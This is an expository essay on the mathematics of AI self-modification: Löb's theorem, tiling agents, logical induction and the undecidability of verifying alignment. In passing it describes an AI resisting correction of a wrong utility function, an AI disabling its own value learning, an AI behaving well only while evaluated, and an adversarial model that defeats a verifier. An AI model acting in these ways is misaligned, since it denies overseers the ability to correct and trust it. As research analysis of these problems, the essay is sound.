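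Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If a hospital AI's reward depends on its own patient records, and no axiom mentions patients in transit, the AI might correctly prove that merging two record formats raises its utility, even though the merge would drop patients in ambulances from the count. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove to be no worse than waiting, so it could freely change anything its utility function ignores.

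A Gödel machine also has to pass up any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that some truths are unprovable in any consistent system that covers arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. For some combinations of environment and utility function, the machine can never prove that a rewrite would help, so it never changes itself. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide a nontrivial question about what an arbitrary program computes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies related self-referential constructions to gates that compare an agent with a proposed modification.

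Schmidhuber replied that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, not with all possible programs. It also only has to prove which option is better, without working out the utility of either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is clearly worth a moment's interruption. Similarly, if a general-purpose learner spends a long time setting itself up in a place where pressing a lever always brings a reward, a short proof could show that it should skip the set-up and press the lever.

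These examples are much simpler than a new hospital planner, whose benefits depend on patients and suppliers. The theorem does not show that useful proofs about such a planner exist, or that the search would find one in time. (Later systems with similar names accept changes on the strength of tests.)

### Why a prover cannot vouch for its equal

Suppose the hospital AI is considering replacing its proof searcher with a faster one. The new searcher will approve edits that the old one never found, so the AI cannot check them all beforehand. It needs a general reason to believe that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

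Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this problem in a 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, whose design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor. Their agent has a goal G and a formal system T, and takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with more computing power. Its argument for doing so is short:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves that b leads to G.
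2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So anything the successor does will lead to G.

The agent reasons in T, so T itself has to prove the middle claim of the argument, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof. The researcher Benja Fallenstein said in the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* that the argument seems perfectly reasonable. The designers trust T, or they would have given the agent a different system.

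Let Prov(φ) mean "T proves φ", where T is a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove Prov(φ) → φ for every φ, including "0 = 1", and it would then prove that 0 = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the case where φ is "0 = 1" is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

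The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's method lets us construct ψ so that T proves it equivalent to "Prov(ψ) → φ". Now assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ, and reason inside T:

1. Suppose that ψ is provable. Then the equivalent sentence "Prov(ψ) → φ" is provable too.
2. A computer can check any proof of ψ, so "Prov(ψ)" is also provable.
3. Together these make φ provable, and by assumption φ is then true.
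4. We have now shown that if ψ is provable, φ is true. That is what ψ says, so we have proved ψ.
5. Since we have a proof of ψ, Prov(ψ) holds, and φ follows.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. To learn that a successor's action is good, an agent that uses T must prove it for itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. This slightly overstates the problem, because an agent can still approve a successor whose behaviour it can check directly, such as a version of the hospital AI that makes identical forecasts in half the time. Many of the forty thousand edits might be like this. The obstacle matters when a successor will make decisions that nobody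 can list in advance, based on proofs that the original agent won't see.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to keep the original proof checker forever. Successors may search for proofs by any method, but they must submit each one to that checker, which goes through it line by line. The mathematician Weaver (2013) pointed out in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that this is odd, because a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems may be certain that the assistant reasons correctly in the same system, and certain how the check will turn out, but still has to do the check. Some proofs would be too long to check. The AI also can't replace the checker, however slow the checker becomes.

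Another remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA(1) adds axioms to the effect that everything PA(0) proves is true, PA(2) does the same for PA(1), and so on up to PA(100). An agent that uses PA(100) can approve a successor that uses PA(99), which can approve one that uses PA(98). After a hundred handovers, the successor has only PA(0) and cannot approve another of its own kind.

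A million handovers would require a million levels. Logicians can extend the tower past all the finite levels, which lets the first agent leave the number of handovers for its successor to choose, but every descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps. Each new version can also prove less than the one that built it, even though self-modification is meant to improve the AI.

Weaver considered changing the rule for action instead of the logic. Under the new rule, the machine could act on a proof that *A is provable* as well as on a proof of A, which would let it rely on its assistant. But some claims cover infinitely many cases, such as "on every future day n, the count includes everyone". The machine might prove that each case is provable without being able to prove the general claim.

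No consistent system containing Peano arithmetic can always take that last step if a computer can list its axioms. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof in the system that 0 = 1". For each n, either A(n) is true and a finite check proves it, or A(n) is false and the system is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system can prove that every A(n) is provable. If it could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

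Weaver's own solution was to add the concept of *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Weaver's system includes the rule that every true statement is assertible, but not the converse. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent that acts on assertible claims can therefore act on a claim when it learns that a copy of itself has proved it.

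The missing rule, that assertible statements are true, would cause a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which is what it denies, so L is false. With the missing rule, it would follow from L being false that L is not assertible. But this is what L states, so L would also be true.

Weaver proved that if the underlying arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. An agent inside the system cannot use this result, because it cannot infer that a statement is true from its being assertible. When it reasons about assertibility, it also cannot use the law that every statement is either true or false. If the hospital AI builds a successor that acts on assertible claims, it can show only that it is assertible that the successor's edits are assertibly safe. Delegation thus adds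 layers of assertibility, and the AI has to decide beforehand how many it will accept.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a trick called parametric polymorphism that lets every generation use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For any statement φ(κ), it has the axiom that if the system proves φ(κ) and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true. The axiom can't introduce a falsehood, because it has no effect when κ is 0, and if the system's theorems are true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1.

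Now suppose the goal is that no patient drops out of the count in the next κ days. Today's AI checks today's edit directly. Tomorrow's version will act only if it has a proof that its own next κ days are safe, and from this today's version can conclude that κ − 1 of those days are safe. Adding today makes κ days. Tomorrow's version can approve its own successor in the same way, and the levels never run out. However, the method works only for goals that an AI can meet one day at a time.

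### The procrastination paradox

Researchers at MIRI also found consistent, infinite sequences of systems in which each system proves that the next one's theorems are true. These sequences seem to solve the problem except when the goal is to do something eventually.

Suppose the hospital AI has to order one batch of a vaccine, and any day will do. Each day's version can place the order or leave it to the next day's version, but it acts only on a proof that the order will eventually go out. Today's version knows that tomorrow's version will also act only on such a proof. It accepts that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true, so it concludes that the order will go out and leaves the job for tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever orders the vaccine.

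Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. In every version, a valid proof reaches a false conclusion, so the systems must include false axioms even though they are consistent. No contradiction arises, because no number of days without an order disproves the claim that an order will come. Consistency rules out proofs of false claims that a program will never do something, but not proofs of false claims that it eventually will.

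The descending tower avoids the paradox because the version at the bottom can't approve a successor and must place the order itself. A deadline has the same effect. With parametric polymorphism, today's version could safely leave the order for tomorrow only if κ were greater than 0, which it cannot prove. Every method that avoids the paradox limits how far an agent can rely on its successors. That may be good, because unlimited trust gave each version a reason to do nothing.

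### When a rational agent keeps its goal

The Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent can prove, not whether it would choose to keep its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) answers the second question for idealised agents that maximise expected utility. The paper assumes that an agent can change itself in any way at any time, and examines which changes it would make.

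Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function to a constant 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
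- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how its changes will affect its behaviour.

For example, suppose the hospital AI gets a utility between 0 and 1 each day, with each day counting for 90% as much as the day before. If it keeps its goal, it scores 0.8 a day, for a total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. If it changes its utility function to a constant 1, it stops dealing with shortages, and its score under the original function falls to 0.1 a day.

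| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing utility to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent doesn't care either way, so it might damage its own goals by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It doesn't require the utility function to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make its code faster.

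This turns Omohundro's observation that an AI has reason to protect its goals into a theorem with stated conditions. The agent must foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by its present utility function. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on which modifications it has made. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the chess player hacking the program that reports the score.

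Proving that a particular design keeps its goal is much harder. The developers would have to show that the code evaluates futures by the present utility function, predicts the effects of its edits correctly, and finds the best action. The edit that lost the patients in ambulances resulted from a failure of prediction. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the consequences of each modification, and called relaxing this assumption an important next step. Their agent also faces no Löbian obstacle, because it has the exact expected utility of every policy and so never has to rely on a proof it hasn't seen.

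The theorem also has unwelcome consequences. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

### What became of the programme

MIRI's researchers didn't expect practical AI to prove that its actions would turn out well. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein called the proof-seeking agent a "toy model" and thought that real systems would have to use probabilities. But Fallenstein gave two reasons to study proof. First, similar problems of self-reference affect simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. Second, an AI may have to decide early on whether a rewrite will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can test that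 in advance, and Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof to be confident enough in such an abstract prediction.

Fallenstein imagined an AI that proves how its software would behave on ideal hardware, then uses probabilities for the real hardware and the outside world. For an image-recognition program, the AI might prove only that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps. The code that checks whether rewrites keep the same goals would need much stronger guarantees.

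Critics replied that advanced AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one formal model would probably prove irrelevant, and they preferred to wait until it was clearer what such an AI would look like. Defenders said that even an unrealistic model shows exactly what is missing. For example, new evidence can lower a probability but can't undo a proof, so a method that relies on collecting proofs can't simply carry over to an agent that weighs probabilities. The critics were right that the leading systems would look nothing like a proof-seeking agent, but the defenders' example identifies a real gap.

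MIRI itself moved on from this work. It started new lines of research in 2017, kept most of them private, and reported at the end of 2020 that they had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It based this view on the pace of AI and the difficulty of the problem. No theorem had shown that stable self-modification was impossible.

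Work on tiling has continued with agents that maximise expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

One version of the theory chooses the agent's whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its outward behaviour. The proof is easy, because for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision.

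In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green $1, so it presses red. It would do better to modify itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

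Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such problems do not arise. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one observation, and that the agent can tell how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent again has no strict preference for modifying itself. Unlike the easier theorem, this one meets the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the *Vingean Principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

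Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They suspect that some limits on self-modification will remain even in more realistic theorems, because the consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can't learn from experience whether the change was wise. They hope to handle agents with limited time to think by building on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

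*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate can be off by up to ε, then a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, so the error does not grow during the proof. The average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, under further conditions that include either a restriction on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other or a requirement that the agent explore.

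An average that shrinks to zero still allows errors to continue forever. If the agent made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make seven in the first million rounds, and the average would keep falling. That would be an excellent record for choices the agent could later reverse. But if even one of those mistakes led it to adopt a modification that permanently changed its goals, it would pursue different goals in every later round.

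## Trusting a successor with high probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem generally prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from vouching for a successor that uses the same proof system. Perhaps the agent could settle for being 99.9% sure that its successor's conclusions are true. It would then need to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, since what a program will do on a given input is a mathematical fact about its code.

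Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for doubt about such facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone who follows the rules must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate doubts about the world, which require observation, from doubts about logic, which thinking alone can settle. The hospital AI has both kinds of doubt, since it doesn't know who will fall ill tomorrow or how a proposed planner treats patients in ambulances, even though it has the planner's full code.

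### Probabilities that refer to themselves

To reason about a successor like itself, an agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. This kind of self-reference can lead to contradictions. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this limit in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). As MIRI explained in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can contain its own probability function even if it can't contain its own truth predicate.

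Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent assigns to a statement φ. Their *reflection principle* is that for any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that the probability it gives φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, but the agent cannot conclude from the principle that the probability is exactly 0.7.

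An agent can avoid the liar paradox if it knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin of error. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that gave it 20% would be certain that the statement was true, so it would have to give it 100%. An agent that gave it 40% would be certain that the statement was false and would have to give it 0%. That leaves exactly 30%. If the agent knew this figure exactly, it would know that the statement was false, and the probability would drop to 0%. But it knows only that the figure is extremely close to 30%. It can therefore think there is a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%, which gives the statement a probability of 30%.

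A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every statement at once, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute that assignment. Yudkowsky therefore did not consider the Löbian obstacle solved. Someone would still have to find a computable version and show, step by step, how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The principle also forces the agent to be certain of something false. Let G be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If the agent gave G a probability below 1, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of G. So G gets a probability of 1, and G is false. To stay consistent, the agent has to suppose that its probability for G is below 1 by an infinitely small amount. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses G to prove that the agent gives zero probability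 to the standard model of arithmetic, which has no infinitely small quantities. It traces the problem to the usual rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, and constructs a weaker kind of probability that avoids it. The agent's mistake resembles the one in the procrastination paradox, where each version believes that the vaccine order will eventually go out, because no finite check can contradict either belief.

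A reader of Yudkowsky's post found that an agent following the reflection principle can also make bad decisions. Let H be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 10%", so that the agent gives H a probability of 10%. Option A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, while option B pays $5. A seems to be worth $9. But an agent that is certain it will choose B can consistently believe that H would probably be true if it chose A, which would make A worth less than $5. So it chooses B. The reflection principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes would follow from an action it is sure it won't take, and an agent deciding whether to modify itself has to consider many such actions.

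### Successors too capable to predict

Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein later developed *reflective oracles*, which let a probabilistic agent form hypotheses about itself and about other agents as powerful as itself. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program will output 1 with probability above 60%, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly 60%, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a paradox. However, as Demski pointed out in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), the oracle lets the agent foresee the result of any computation, including its own. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but no realistic agent can do this.

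Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the harder case in a technical report, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). Vingean reflection means reasoning about a system, usually one much like yourself, when you can't predict exactly what it will do. If an AI could work out every order its successor would place, it would have little need for the successor. The online explanation *Vingean reflection* gives a rule for such reasoning in the theory of tiling agents, that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside general statements. The hospital AI may rely on "every edit my successor makes will have passed the check", but not on "my successor's next edit will be to the invoice code".

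Fallenstein and Soares mostly reviewed agents that use proofs, which they considered the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Logical induction, which came out the following year, offered a model that uses probabilities.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives the statement that day. A slow process proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs that buy and sell in response to the prices. Each must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

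A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A gain or loss counts as possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader that never held more than one share could repeatedly buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents. Its profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. (The one-share limit matters because a trader that took ever larger risks wouldn't count as exploiting the market.) *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalises the argument. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics that the prices don't reflect,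 a trader can use it to make money, so the prices must come to reflect it. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, for example, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds such prices. It combines all the efficient traders into a single firm. The firm takes trader number k, stops it from losing more than b dollars, and copies its trades at a scale of 2^(−k−b). It does this for every k and every whole-dollar budget b. The firm's total possible loss is then at most

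Σ 2^(−k−b) · b = $2.

If any one trader made unlimited profits, the firm would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's profits and lose at most $2 on all the other traders combined.

The algorithm then sets each day's prices to limit the firm's gain, raising the price of anything the firm would buy and lowering the price of anything it would sell. The traders' orders must change continuously with prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices leave the firm with nothing to gain. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. Over all time the firm can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so none of its traders can exploit the market.

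A computer can calculate these probabilities, unlike those in the 2013 proof. They also work for statements resembling the liar paradox, such as one that claims its own price on day n will be below 80 cents. Traders buy this statement when its price is below 80 cents and sell it when the price is above. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will land on.

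A logical inductor can come to trust the axioms it started from. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. But a logical inductor based on it becomes almost certain that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The inductor stays uncertain forever about whether there is a contradiction of any length.

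### What self-trust permits

The theorem that matters most for successors is about *self-trust*. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as the days go by". If a logical inductor were to learn that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it would consider φ at least about 95% likely now, even if φ currently looks improbable.

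Suppose the hospital AI currently gives a 60% probability that edit 500 keeps every patient in the shortage count. It expects another week of computing to change this to either 96% or 24%, with equal chances. These average to 60%, as they should, because a logical inductor's current probability approaches the average of what it expects to believe later. Making the edit today would carry a 40% risk of losing patients from the count.

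The AI could instead leave the decision to next week's version, with instructions to make the edit only if that version is more than 95% confident that the edit is harmless. By self-trust, if next week's version makes the edit, the risk that it is harmful is at most about 5%. There is a 50% chance that next week's version will make the edit, so the risk of a harmful edit, as estimated today, is at most about 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. The AI can work this out without knowing what next week's version will discover, as Vingean reflection requires.

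The proof-seeking agent got stuck because it needed to know that whatever its successor proves is true. Here the AI only needs to trust that whatever it later considers 95% likely is at least about 95% likely. Next week's version can trust the version after it in the same way, so trust doesn't weaken with each generation the way it does in the descending tower of proof systems.

The formal theorem includes an exception for paradoxes. Take the sentence "next week I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the AI learned that next week's figure would be 50% or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false and give it a probability close to zero today. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. This lets the AI trust its later judgement in general but still expect to be wrong about sentences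 like this one.

### No error rate for a given day

A risk of 2.5% might be acceptable for a single edit, but with forty thousand edits, the hospital AI needs to keep the risk of each to about one in four million. It could demand a later probability above 99.999975%, and the theorem allows a threshold that high. But if the shortfall is still one in a thousand on the day of the edit, the risk could be about four thousand times too large. Garrabrant and colleagues provide no useful limit on the shortfall for any particular day, and they call their algorithm's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

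Better mathematics can't remove this problem entirely. If we had a computable timetable that gave, for every provable statement and every level of confidence, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level, we could use it to find out whether any statement was provable. We would run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day when the price was too low for the timetable. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method for deciding what is provable exists, so no such timetable can exist either. A timetable for some narrow class of statements, such as claims about edits to one hospital's software, could still exist, but someone would have to find it.

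The criterion also permits any finite number of mistakes, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from them. An inductor could have absurd prices for its first million days and still qualify. Self-trust doesn't protect against mistakes during that time, because it only relates the AI's current beliefs to its later ones. If the AI overlooks the ambulances both this week and next, the two beliefs will agree.

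A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next. In a 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky was happy to put a vision system based on statistical learning into a Friendly AI, provided that the system's algorithm was well understood and it made no policy decisions. He was much more nervous about learned components that choose policies, especially policies for self-modification, where an error could "twist the future purpose of the system".

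The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggested in the same discussion that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he would gladly accept a 99.999% guarantee, and that this was what success would look like. But he didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even 90%, because a superintelligent AI would operate in conditions unlike those of the tests. So even the best-known advocate of proof would accept a high probability, but he doubted that anyone could justify the number. Logical induction doesn't supply such a number either.

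### From trusting yourself to trusting others

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. This definition covers an AI and its successor, but also people deciding whether to change an AI, and an AI that might want to manipulate the people who can change it.

Their theorems about updateless agents assume that the agent is very good at reasoning about itself. Logical induction is the obvious way to make this assumption more realistic, but it is hard to combine with updatelessness. An updateless agent judges its policy by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also has prices for only finitely many statements on any given day. A statement that lists all of those prices is longer than any statement that has a price, so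 it has no price of its own. Yet the agent needs probabilities for such statements if its policy is to depend on what it believes. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would produce a good tiling theorem, but haven't proved it.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reported a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. He had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it.

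According to *understanding trust project update* (2026), the earlier work treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain, while Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic and closer to what happened at the hospital, where an edit that changed the AI's goal looked like routine work on file formats.

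More recently, Demski has focused less on perfecting decision theory and more on modelling something closer to what happens in AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

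The market picture suggests part of an answer. A trader in the human market could copy the AI's prices. If the AI was usually right, the trader would make money until the human prices caught up, and by then people would have learned to trust the AI. But the trader can profit only from questions that people eventually settle. The AI could earn an excellent reputation on theorems and software bugs without giving any evidence about whether its successor will keep its goals over the next million edits. An AI might also behave well only while people were evaluating it. Demski's research summary for MATS makes a related point, that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be reliable, often on purpose.

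### The case for having a theory

Christiano thought there was a good chance that people would build systems that modify themselves quite well in practice before anyone had a formalism that could capture value stability, just as evolution produced capable humans without any such theory. He argued that if you don't understand why something works, it is reasonably likely to do something other than what you want. A sensible first step is to develop a formalism in which goal stability makes sense. This argument for the work doesn't depend on any AI ever running a logical inductor.

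One critic replied that no extra formalism was needed, since an AI that maximises its present utility function already has a reason to protect it. Christiano answered that, with current understanding, an AI built on this plan wouldn't do anything productive, so nobody would build it. People would instead build systems they understood less well, which had been observed to behave well but might not continue to. He compared such systems to organisations, cities and economies.

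He was right about what people would build. Claude's developers rely on tests and reviews rather than a theory of stable goals. It is much less clear whether the theory can catch up with practice. In 2024 Demski was optimistic about better theorems but thought tiling results were still a long way from yielding any non-obvious advice for developers.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed an easier target. Researchers could assume that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, and look for probabilistic guarantees about what the system beneath it converges to. Demski replied that if developers don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own preferences about self-improvement. He added that any system worth building would converge too slowly for a guarantee about its final state to help.

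## Whether a program's or a network's goals can be proved

Demski worried about systems whose learned algorithm nobody knows. Several papers argue that developers couldn't prove what an AI will do even if they had all of its code or weights and as much time as they liked. These papers rely mostly on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

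Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is never dropping a patient from the shortage count. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

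The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose we had a perfect checker for dropped patients and wanted to know whether some program M ever stops. We could write a new program that runs M in isolation and, if M stops, drops a patient. By running the checker on the new program, we could find out whether M stops. No algorithm can do that for every M, so the perfect checker can't exist.

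Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a verifier that receives a model's code and a judge, a function that decides whether each output is acceptable. The verifier must report whether the model would satisfy the judge on every input. They describe an adversarial model for which any such verifier would give the wrong verdict. The model could run the verifier on its own code, then produce unacceptable outputs if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable ones if the verdict is "misaligned".

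*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It tries to turn the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's informal case into theorems. The word "unverifiability" comes from Yampolskiy, who used it in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or intelligent agents. His main argument was that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, which creates a regress.

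For an AI that doesn't change, the claim is that no verifier can be infallible, fast and complete, meaning that it certifies every safe system. If the AI may receive unlimited inputs, its safety is undecidable by Rice's theorem, and by Gödel's theorem some safe systems have no proof of safety. If the AI runs on one particular finite machine, a verifier could in principle check every possible state, but even chess has around 10^44 positions. Whether safety holds on every possible finite machine is also undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

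These results rule out a perfect verifier, but an imperfect one can still be useful. It can reject everything it fails to prove safe within an hour, which makes it sound and fast but incomplete. Many compilers similarly reject some programs that would run correctly, because the compiler can't establish this in advance. Developers also need guarantees only for the machines they will use, not for every finite machine that could exist. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI might turn into any finite machine.

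### When the program rewrites itself

In the self-modifying case, a rule Φ takes the code x of one version and produces the code Φ(x) of the next. The paper defines x as *preserving* safety if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. It proves that, under a few conditions, no algorithm can decide this for every x. The main conditions are that the next version's behaviour depends only on the present version's behaviour, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem, since preserving safety under Φ is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

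Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after its next change, but the paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the change deletes every answer except one. No safe program stays safe after this change, so for a program known to be safe, the answer is always no. The difficulty in the theorem comes from not knowing whether the program was safe to begin with.

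The paper is also wrong to conclude that an AI can have a lasting certificate of safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose a program's first version prints 1, its second prints 2, and so on forever. Its behaviour never settles, yet it is trivial to prove that no version will print a negative number, even if the same rule for producing new versions would make some other program unsafe.

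One version of the worry is sound, though. Suppose the hospital AI proposes an edit after which it will run some program M in the background and, if M ever finishes, drop the patients in ambulances. The present version may be safe and the edit easy to read, but no method can judge this edit correctly for every M, because such a method would solve the halting problem. A sensible gate would refuse every edit of this kind that it couldn't settle, including harmless ones where M runs forever.

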